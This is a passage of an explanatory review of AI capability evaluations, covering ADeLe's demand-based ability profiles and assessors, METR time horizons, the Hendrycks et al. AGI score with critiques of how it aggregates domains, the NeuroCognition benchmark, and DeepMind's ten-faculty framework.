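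Zhou and colleagues list the shortage of very hard items among their main limitations. They propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10 and above, for items that the first rubric puts in its top level. They would also add harder questions, such as those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that was very difficult for models when it appeared in 2025. They expect the estimates for older, weaker models to change little, since those models would fail nearly all the new items. The estimates for strong models could change a lot. Until strong models are tested on such items, readers can conclude little more from an ability of 7 or 8 than that the test was too easy.

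The team checked whether it needed so many items by removing many whose demand profiles closely resembled others. The 15 models had nearly the same profiles on the remaining 6,179 items as on the full set. Testing a model on the smaller set takes less work, but it still lacks the hard items missing from the full set.

### The profiles of 15 models

The study covers six OpenAI models, from the early Babbage-002 to o1, five of Meta's Llama 3 models, and four small models from DeepSeek. None is newer than January 2025, so the results are for models that companies have since replaced several times.

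Ability on the knowledge scales mostly increased with model size. The largest models scored highest, and small models scored low even when they reasoned well. The DeepSeek models show this clearly. DeepSeek distilled them, meaning it trained them on the output of a much larger model, and they picked up a good deal of its reasoning but much less of its knowledge.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at mind modelling, and this was true even of a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhou and colleagues found the mind-modelling result surprising. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning may help because such questions require a model to separate the facts from what each person believes.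 They advise caution, because the battery has so few items on mind modelling. The small distilled models did poorly at spatial reasoning, however, which may require a model to be large as well as to reason at length.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and the others only 2,000, which may explain some of the difference on hard items. The models also differ in size, training data and maker. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, with the same token limit.

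In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every ability scale. Ability scores have no ceiling, unlike average scores, which flatten out near 100% even if models are still improving. Zhou and colleagues take the small gains as evidence of diminishing returns from size. This is reasonable, but it rests on two families, and the two largest Llama models come from different releases (3.2 for the 90-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the 405-billion one).

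In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team reports similar gains for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Like o1, GPT-5 did better than standard models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what a user wants, but it still succeeded less often as the demands of the tasks rose.

### Human reference points

ADeLe profiles now exist for 21 models, none of them Claude models. When related scales are averaged into ten groups, the best score so far rises roughly linearly with release date in every group except attention. In each group, at least one model has passed level 5. On the academic knowledge scales, passing level 5 means succeeding on more than half of the items that require graduate-level knowledge. The trend is probably real, since it also holds at the lower levels, which have plenty of items. The exact values of the latest scores are much less certain, for the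 reasons given above.

School tests allow a rough comparison between models and people. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, publishes some of its questions along with the share of students who answered them correctly. The comparison uses 183 questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and an imaginary student who solves every question that at least 20% of students solved and fails the rest. This student represents someone at about the top fifth of the age group, and the usual curve gives the student an ability profile. The best models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of scales that the questions cover. The dates are approximate because real students miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones.

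In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate ADeLe's scales to the world population. They checked its tenfold step between levels against results from five sources, including TIMSS, the PISA tests of 15-year-olds and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. Several of the researchers had also worked on ADeLe.

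The people who took these tests are not typical of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the results. For example, one PISA question, which 19% of the students tested answered correctly, gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and asks for his walking speed. The researchers gave a language model the question, this percentage and a description of the students, and asked it to estimate what percentage of all people in 2025 would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

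They compared these estimates with ADeLe's demand levels and calculated how much each step up actually reduces the share of people who succeed. Each step divided that share by about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. On these figures, going from level 1 to level 4 makes success about 33,000 times rarer for volume but only about five times rarer for quantitative reasoning. A model at level 4 on both scales would then be far more unusual, by human standards, in volume than in quantitative reasoning. The longest spoke on a model's radar chart therefore doesn't necessarily show the ability in which it most exceeds people.

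The factors are uncertain. To test the adjustment, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one group of test-takers, such as those from one country, and asked them to estimate the result for the whole sample. The estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. Each country's own result, unadjusted, was off by about 13 points on average on TIMSS and ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately than any of the five language models did. The adjustment therefore added little or nothing on TIMSS, and extrapolating from a school test to the whole world is a much bigger step. For mind modelling, harder levels even appeared easier for people, probably because there were so few items. Still, the factors for volume and spatial reasoning are so far apart that a common factor of ten looks unlikely.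 Comparing different models on the same scale is safer than comparing a model's scores across scales.

### Predicting success on single items

A profile is more useful if it helps someone decide whether to trust a model with a new question. For this purpose, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 models. An assessor is a program that estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly before the model tries it.

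The main assessor is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree groups items through a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above level 3 and then whether the demand for formal knowledge is above level 2, and estimates the success rate of each group. The forest's only inputs are the 18 demand levels and unguessability. The team compared it with two assessors that use the question's wording. One is a random forest that uses the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other is Llama-3.1-8B, which the team fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success from the full text.

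Two measures are used to judge the predictions. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the assessor ranks items. It is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that the model got wrong. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

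The other measure, expected calibration error, concerns whether the probabilities are accurate. Among items with a predicted success rate of about 70%, the model should get about 70% right. The team sorts the predictions into ten equal bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and averages the gaps between prediction and result:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of items in the band) × |actual success rate − average prediction|

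An assessor can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right. An assessor that used only this average and predicted 71% for every item would have almost no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its predictions would not distinguish hard items from easy ones.

The following averages over the 15 models give more weight to the more accurate ones:

| Test items come from | Measure | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
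|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Unseen tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Unseen tasks | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Unseen benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unseen benchmarks | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

For familiar tasks, the team trained each assessor on nine tenths of the items and tested it on the rest, so the assessor had already seen other questions of the same kind. A company that uses a model for one type of work and records the model's mistakes is in a similar position. It could send questions with a low predicted chance of success to a stronger model or to a person. On these tasks, the demand-based assessor ranks the items no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, but its probabilities are more accurate and a person can read its inputs.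 It trained in 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the Llama assessor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. However, each new question must be rated on 18 rubrics before the demand-based assessor can make a prediction.

To test predictions on unseen tasks, the team left whole tasks out of the training data. These tasks were not very new to the assessor, because the training data could still include other tasks from the same benchmark. For example, an assessor tested on MMLU-Pro's biology questions might have trained on its chemistry and health questions. The result is good evidence that predictions carry over to a new subject in a familiar format.

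Leaving out whole benchmarks better reflects what happens when someone puts a model to a new use. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the assessor ranks them correctly three times in four. That is useful for deciding what to check first but not good enough to replace checking. The word embeddings did worse than chance, with an AUROC of only 0.40 for GPT-4o. The assessor using them may have learned which vocabulary went with difficult benchmarks in the training data, which can mislead it when the subject changes. The demand-based assessor was clearly more robust, but the new benchmarks were still written questions with definite answers, so the results don't show whether ADeLe can predict success in long projects, in conversation or in work with other software.

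### Where the predictions weaken

The averages hide a large difference between types of model. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell only from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.82 on unseen benchmarks. For o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama assessor's 0.70. The advantage in ranking on unseen benchmarks therefore comes mostly from models that don't reason at length, which are no longer the leading models. The demand-based assessor still gave much more accurate probabilities for o1, with a calibration error of 0.02 compared with 0.10 for the fine-tuned Llama assessor.

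Zhou and colleagues blame the data for most of the decline. Twenty benchmarks cover only some mixtures of demands, so an unseen benchmark may require a mixture missing from the assessor's training data. They also say that too few items are hard enough for the strongest models, which leaves fewer failures to learn from. They expect a battery with better coverage to bring results on new benchmarks up to those on familiar ones. Errors by the AI raters and graders, lucky guesses and randomness in the models' answers also limit how well any assessor can do, they add, so better raters should improve the results. These explanations are sensible, but the improvements are still predictions about a future version of the test. Reasoning models may also fail for reasons that the 18 scales leave out.

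GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on familiar tasks, at 0.88. Its results may be less noisy than other models' because it rated the tasks' demands and the team removed items on which the two graders disagreed about its answers. This advantage is probably small, since Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct reached 0.87 without it.

The ADeLe Team overstates these results in its announcement of the *Nature* paper, saying that the method predicts success on new tasks with "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.83. Accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, would be a poor measure anyway, because someone who knew nothing about the items could be right 84% of the time by forecasting that o1 would solve all of them.

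The team also tried using only the six inputs that mattered most to the assessors: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. The AUROC was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for all 19 inputs. Zhou and colleagues welcome this as a sign that good predictions need only a few dimensions. It also means that the predictions are little evidence for 18 separate abilities. The extra scales may help to explain why a model fails, but showing that would take separate evidence.

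### Predicting from the profile alone

The random forest learns from thousands of a model's past answers, so it can predict success without using ability scores such as 4.3. Testing the ability profile itself requires predicting success from abilities and demands alone. Zhou and colleagues do this in an appendix, using a formula that needs no training.

For each scale, the formula subtracts the item's demand level from the model's ability and puts the difference through the standard logistic curve, with k at 1. This gives 18 separate chances of success. The formula adds the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth value and combines them all with a generalised mean:

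S = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₉^r) / 19)^(1/r)

The setting r controls how much a single low value matters. When r is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which low values pull down further, and for very negative r it is close to the lowest value. The team tried three settings, and 0.25 gave the best ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11.

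The profile therefore helps predict which items a model will solve, but its score of 0.76 is below the 0.84 that the random forest reaches on familiar tasks using the demand levels. Its probabilities are also about ten times further off than the forest's. Zhou and colleagues describe no held-out items for this test, so the profile may be predicting some of the same answers it was built from. That makes the 0.76 somewhat inflated, and it is not directly comparable with the random forest's 0.75 on unseen benchmarks, which is a harder test.

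The formula also fits badly with how the team explains failures. In the team's introductory example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second ability falls two levels short, so the team predicts failure and names that ability as the cause. But the four separate chances of success are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. With r at 0.25, the setting that predicts best, they combine to 57%, because the other abilities make up for the weak one.

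In psychometrics, abilities are called compensatory if strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Someone who can't make out a person's face may still recognise their voice, but good spatial reasoning can't usually make up for knowing no chemistry. The explanation of the four-ability example assumes that abilities don't compensate for one another, while the formula assumes that they partly do. The results suggest some compensation on average, though the amount may vary between pairs of abilities. If a model falls below the required level in one ability, users therefore have a reason to doubt its answer, but not enough to conclude that the model will fail.

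### Comparison with time horizons

The best-known alternative rates models on a single dimension, how long tasks take skilled people. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a logistic curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which it has a 50% chance of success.

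A time horizon is calculated in nearly the same way as ADeLe's ability estimate for volume, the scale that rates how long an item takes a competent person. The ADeLe Team points out that its preprint came out a few weeks earlier and argues that a single dimension has limited power to explain and predict performance. A legal question and a geometry problem may both take ten minutes, and a time horizon then predicts the same chance of success on both, even for a model that knows a lot of law and is very bad at geometry.

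An assessor that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability comes closest to testing this argument. Its AUROC was 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the full set of inputs. Length and format therefore predict a good part of a model's success, and the other demands add useful information. However, this comparison used ADeLe's questions, most of which are short. METR's tasks vary much more in length, so length could well be a better predictor there. The two sides' results come from different tasks, so neither set settles the matter.

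METR's measure has some advantages over ADeLe's. Its times come from people who did the work, whereas ADeLe's come from GPT-4o's judgement of a written question. ADeLe's top level for volume is meant for work that would take at least 16 hours, but nobody timed a person on the items GPT-4o placed there. An hour of skilled work is also easier to understand than level 4 in metacognition. METR's tasks are closer to real jobs because the models act as agents that write and run code, while in ADeLe they only answer questions.

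The two methods agree on the direction of progress. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. ADeLe's best volume scores have risen roughly linearly, and because each level represents about ten times as much work as the one below it, this also means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can handle.

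## The AGI score built from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from human intelligence tests, whereas ADeLe's makers wrote their own scales for rating tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to give a measurable meaning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that companies and researchers use in conflicting ways. They define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their method scores a model on ten abilities and adds the scores into a total, the AGI score. A model that scores 100% meets the definition.

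The list follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities. McGrew, who helped develop tests around that theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a list of human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

### The ten domains

Each domain contributes up to ten percentage points. The scores below date from 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 came out in 2023.

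| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
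| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing new memories. Its total is more than double GPT-4's, largely because of gains in reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision.

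The score compares a model with one educated person, so the model doesn't need the combined knowledge of every specialist. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, and they don't treat the score as a forecast of which jobs AI will automate. But 100% is a higher standard than the definition suggests. It requires scoring in the top tenth of people on a reasoning test, as well as doing competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus, and few graduates could do all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical person with a degree. They give totals for two models but none for an actual adult, so it is unclear what a typical well-educated person would score.

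### From tasks to a domain score

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts:

| Part | Points available | What a model has to do | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | Reach 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Reach the 90th percentile of people on Raven's matrices, both in words and in pictures | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Match people on two tests about what others know and believe | 2 |
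| Planning | 1 | Reach 90% on two sets of planning problems | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |

Raven's matrices are puzzles in which a three-by-three grid of figures follows a hidden pattern and the last figure is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of these puzzles, each with a version in words and one in pictures. For each version, a model gets no points if it does worse than the average person, one if it is between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it is higher. In the Wisconsin test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one is the rule. The tester says only whether each choice was right, and occasionally changes the rule without warning.

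GPT-5 scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 7 out of 10. This total counts the thresholds it passed. It doesn't measure performance, or estimate ability as ADeLe does.

The count can hide large differences. Visual perception covers five tasks, such as captioning images and spotting what is wrong in a video. A model gets two points for being proficient at one of them and four for being proficient at all five, so GPT-5, which got two, could be proficient at anywhere from one to four of them. For visual reasoning, a model has to exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks to get any points. GPT-5 got none, but it may have narrowly missed one threshold or failed badly on all five. The scale also has a ceiling, so a model that can prove new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that can do well in a school competition.

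### A specification of tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their method as a specification of tasks, not a dataset or an automatic test. They say what a model should be able to do, give examples, and leave testers to check it by hand with the best tests available. Meeting some of their thresholds is enough to earn the points. For example, a model that scores 86% on LogiQA earns the points for deduction, provided that it hasn't memorised the questions. Other thresholds, including those for theory of mind, are only minimum conditions.

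Testers can replace questions that have leaked into training data, so the definition stays useful longer than a fixed benchmark would. But the totals are harder to reproduce, because two careful testers could choose different questions or disagree about whether a model's drawing of an elephant has the right labels. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will arrive at their own estimates, and expect readers to judge whether the grading was reasonable. They don't report how closely independent graders agree, so a difference of two or three points between models may mean little.

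Manual testing may also explain why newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the project's website still showed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when running in software that lets it work as an agent, but gave no new total. GPT-5's 57% is therefore weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would score.

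The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with proposed tests of general intelligence, and notes that nobody has directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their adaptation task as related to this benchmark, so Astra might well earn the point that GPT-5 missed on the AGI score.

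A new total would not settle whether AGI has arrived, because other definitions measure different things. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago. Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several definitions, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition that counts task performance but failed under the psychometric one, which also requires abilities such as memory storage.

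### Memory and its substitutes

To test memory storage, a tester gives the model the kinds of things people ordinarily have to remember, such as a phone number, a short story or the names and hobbies of several fictional people. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks about this material in a new session with external tools switched off. The model has to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words and add almost no wrong ones. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the ten points for memory storage.

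Users may not notice this weakness, because a model can keep a long conversation or a whole set of documents in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. They argue that relying on the context window in this way takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not work for tasks that build up weeks of information.

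The paper's other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. This reduces hallucinations (invented facts), but the model's own recall stays just as unreliable. The AGI score therefore tests hallucination with search switched off and requires an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored zero out of four points on this test.

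The rules could seem too strict, since people also keep diaries and look things up. Whether to allow such aids depends on the purpose of the profile. Someone choosing a system for office work would want to test it with the notes and search tools it will use on the job, while a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned would switch them off. According to the AGI Society, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A profile is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which aids the system had.

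### Adding up the domains

Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, so the total score equals the arithmetic mean of the domain percentages. GPT-5 scored 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%, for a mean of 57%. A strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another, but no domain can contribute more than ten points.

Low scores reduce the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero for GPT-5, which has a zero among its scores.

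Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a stricter total than the arithmetic mean, because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex machine can limit the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken a mind to an engine held back by its worst components. They warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

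Fourati combines the ten domain scores using the generalised mean, the formula used in ADeLe to combine a model's chances of success on different scales. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when its exponent, p, is 1, the geometric mean when p is 0 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. For uneven scores, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is lower still. Fourati averages the total over every p from −1 to 1, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. This "coherence-based" measure gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 24%.

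One weakness of the measure is that its final score for GPT-5, 24%, depends partly on an arbitrary number. The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% in Fourati's table, although the true value is zero. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%.

Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, while 57% is much higher. This is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. An easier set of puzzles would have appeared to support the arithmetic mean.

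Zeros cause a deeper problem for any strict average. In the AGI score, zero means only that the model passed no threshold. GPT-5 could have earned one point for memory storage by reproducing a phone number and a few other short sequences after two days. That point would have raised its arithmetic mean from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean from 0% to 49%. Few people would think such a small skill had taken the model halfway to general intelligence.

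How far strengths compensate for weaknesses probably depends on the task. A model without lasting memory can still answer a legal question, but it may be of little use for managing a project that lasts months. No single value of p can be right for both tasks. This is a good reason to prefer the profile to any total score, and to choose how to combine the scores only once the model's intended use is clear.

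### The weight of each domain

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI systems, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but that relationship may not hold for machines. Equal weights also reward breadth and leave testers less room to choose weights that favour a particular model.

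Equal weights are not entirely neutral, though, because the score still depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total, compared with 10% for reasoning. If storage and retrieval were a single domain, as they are in some versions of the theory of human intelligence, GPT-5 would score about 61%.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights ignore how abilities support one another. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. Reynolds proposes treating general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", an idea from the philosophy of science. Members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds argues that general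 intelligence similarly consists of a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under stress.

On this view, abilities that support many others should count for more. Reynolds suggests calculating each weight as:

weight = λ × (link with general ability in people) + (1 − λ) × (assumed importance to other abilities)

Both quantities are shares that add up to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the human data always count for more, and report how much the total changes. An illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and reading/writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed.

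Applying these weights to the published profiles gives GPT-4 about 30% and GPT-5 about 64%. Both totals are higher than under equal weights because the extra weight goes mostly to domains where the models are already strong. Memory storage, Reynolds's main example of an ability that a general intelligence can't do without, counts for less. A weighted average can't make any ability indispensable, since enough points in other domains will always make up for its absence. The weights also rely mostly on how abilities vary among people, and Hendrycks and colleagues had a good reason not to assume that they vary the same way among machines.

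| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% |
| Fourati's coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's result for GPT-5 starts from an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the published figure, but this difference is too small to matter here. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 by every method except the geometric mean, which doesn't distinguish them. The methods differ much more in how far they place either model from 100%.

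Reynolds also objects to testing a model only once. If a model scored 70% on reasoning but only 30% on similar problems a day later, the first score would be misleading. The example is odd for most language models, because their parameters don't change between sessions, so a day's delay alone can't make them forget how to reason. But a changed prompt, random variation or an update by the company could still alter the result.

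Reynolds proposes three measures to detect such changes: whether a profile keeps its shape under different conditions, whether a model retains what it has been taught, and whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts. The first measure is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the average correlation between the model's original profile and its profiles under changed conditions. It would miss some serious failures. If every domain score fell by half, the profile would keep its shape and the measure would still be 1, its maximum.

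### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

All these totals assume that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. There are several reasons to doubt this. Counting the letter *r* in "raspberry" tests basic reading in a child, but language models process text in tokens, not single letters, so the question partly tests whether a model can work out the spelling of its input. GPT-4 got no points for this part of the reading domain, although it wrote essays well enough for full marks in writing.

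In other cases, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference between people and AI systems. An AI system computes an image directly, while a person has to imagine it and then usually needs tools to draw it. The researchers still include image generation as an indirect measure of the ability to turn an idea into a picture. Speed tests have a similar problem, because a person's reaction time gives some information about their nervous system, but a model's also depends on the computer it runs on.

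In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) present NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from three tests that psychologists use with people: Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and a test of spatial working memory. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and to small groups of people.

In the spatial test, a player opens boxes to find a hidden token. Once found, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before, so the player has to remember which boxes are ruled out. The easy version has 8 boxes and one token at a time, while the hard version has 12 boxes and two. The score rewards finding tokens and penalises needless moves:

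score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

In the Wisconsin test, completing a rule takes five correct choices in a row, and the score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses used. Completing a rule in ten guesses scores 0.5, and an unfinished rule scores zero. The Raven's test has 140 picture items and 200 text items, which use letters and other symbols in place of figures.

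Language models keep no record of earlier moves unless someone supplies it, so Haznitrama and colleagues had to change the spatial test to give the models the full history on every turn. The changed test requires models to use this information but not to remember it. The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it, so most of their difficulty came from having to remember earlier moves.

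The models had the history but still struggled when the boxes appeared only as an image, and several scored close to zero on the hard version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have, whereas people have trouble remembering it. A simpler explanation, at least for GPT-5, is that it probably had trouble mainly with reading the image, since adding the same information as text raised its score from 0.63 to 0.99. If so, the image version mostly measured GPT-5's vision.

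The Raven's results support the same conclusion. People in an earlier study got 81% of the picture items right, but the nine people who tried the text items got only about 44%. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning, which should not depend on the format. But if one version is harder for people and the other is harder for models, a model's standing relative to people depends heavily on which version the tester picks.

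The models did best on the Wisconsin test, and the strongest matched or exceeded people on its text version. But Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no point for the same test. Both results may be right, since the presentation, the scoring and the models' settings all differed. A model's result can depend a lot on how researchers adapt a human test.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for each model. The correlations with people were 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about as high as those between one person and another. The other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. The tests may therefore be hard for the two strongest models for more human-like reasons. Or these two may have overcome the problems with images that the other models had, and now fail only on the harder versions.

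There is little evidence that the three tests measure separate abilities in models. The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks, which suggests that it mostly ranks models as other tests do. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. Construct validity also requires each test to agree especially well with other tests of the same ability. The Raven's picture items correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, but for only six models. The spatial test correlated at 0.43 with a test of using information from long texts, and the Wisconsin test correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks. With so few models, chance alone could easily produce either of the last two correlations.

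## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and the OECD's expert ratings

The AGI score doesn't show how many people would do better than a given model. Google DeepMind proposes to measure this by giving people and AI systems the same tests and reporting the share of people that each system outperforms. The OECD instead asked a panel of experts to judge how close AI has come to nine human abilities.

### The ten faculties

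*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out DeepMind's framework of ten broad abilities, called faculties. Eight are basic, and two are composite, meaning that each requires several basic faculties together.

| Faculty | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Basic | Taking in images, sound, text and other information |
| Generation | Basic | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
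| Attention | Basic | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Basic | Gaining knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Basic | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Basic | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences |
| Metacognition | Basic | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Basic | Planning, resisting habitual responses, switching between tasks |
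| Problem solving | Composite | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Composite | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

The list includes many of the same abilities as the AGI score but groups them differently. Working memory is a separate domain in the AGI score, while Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions because it combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They leave out speed, another AGI score domain, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would instead measure it alongside every faculty. Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, which they note could be harmful, so a high score isn't necessarily desirable.

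Burnell and colleagues judge a faculty by what a system does, regardless of how it does it. A system that recalls last week's conversation by searching its saved notes would therefore get credit for memory, but it would not get that credit under the AGI score's rules.

The researchers drew the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and present it as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some tasks that most people can do. For example, one that can't plan should struggle with long projects. They acknowledge that such links still need evidence. The faculties also overlap. For example, the list puts the ability to ignore distractions under attention, but many psychologists count it as an executive function. One weakness could therefore lower a system's results on several faculties.

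### From raw scores to a percentile

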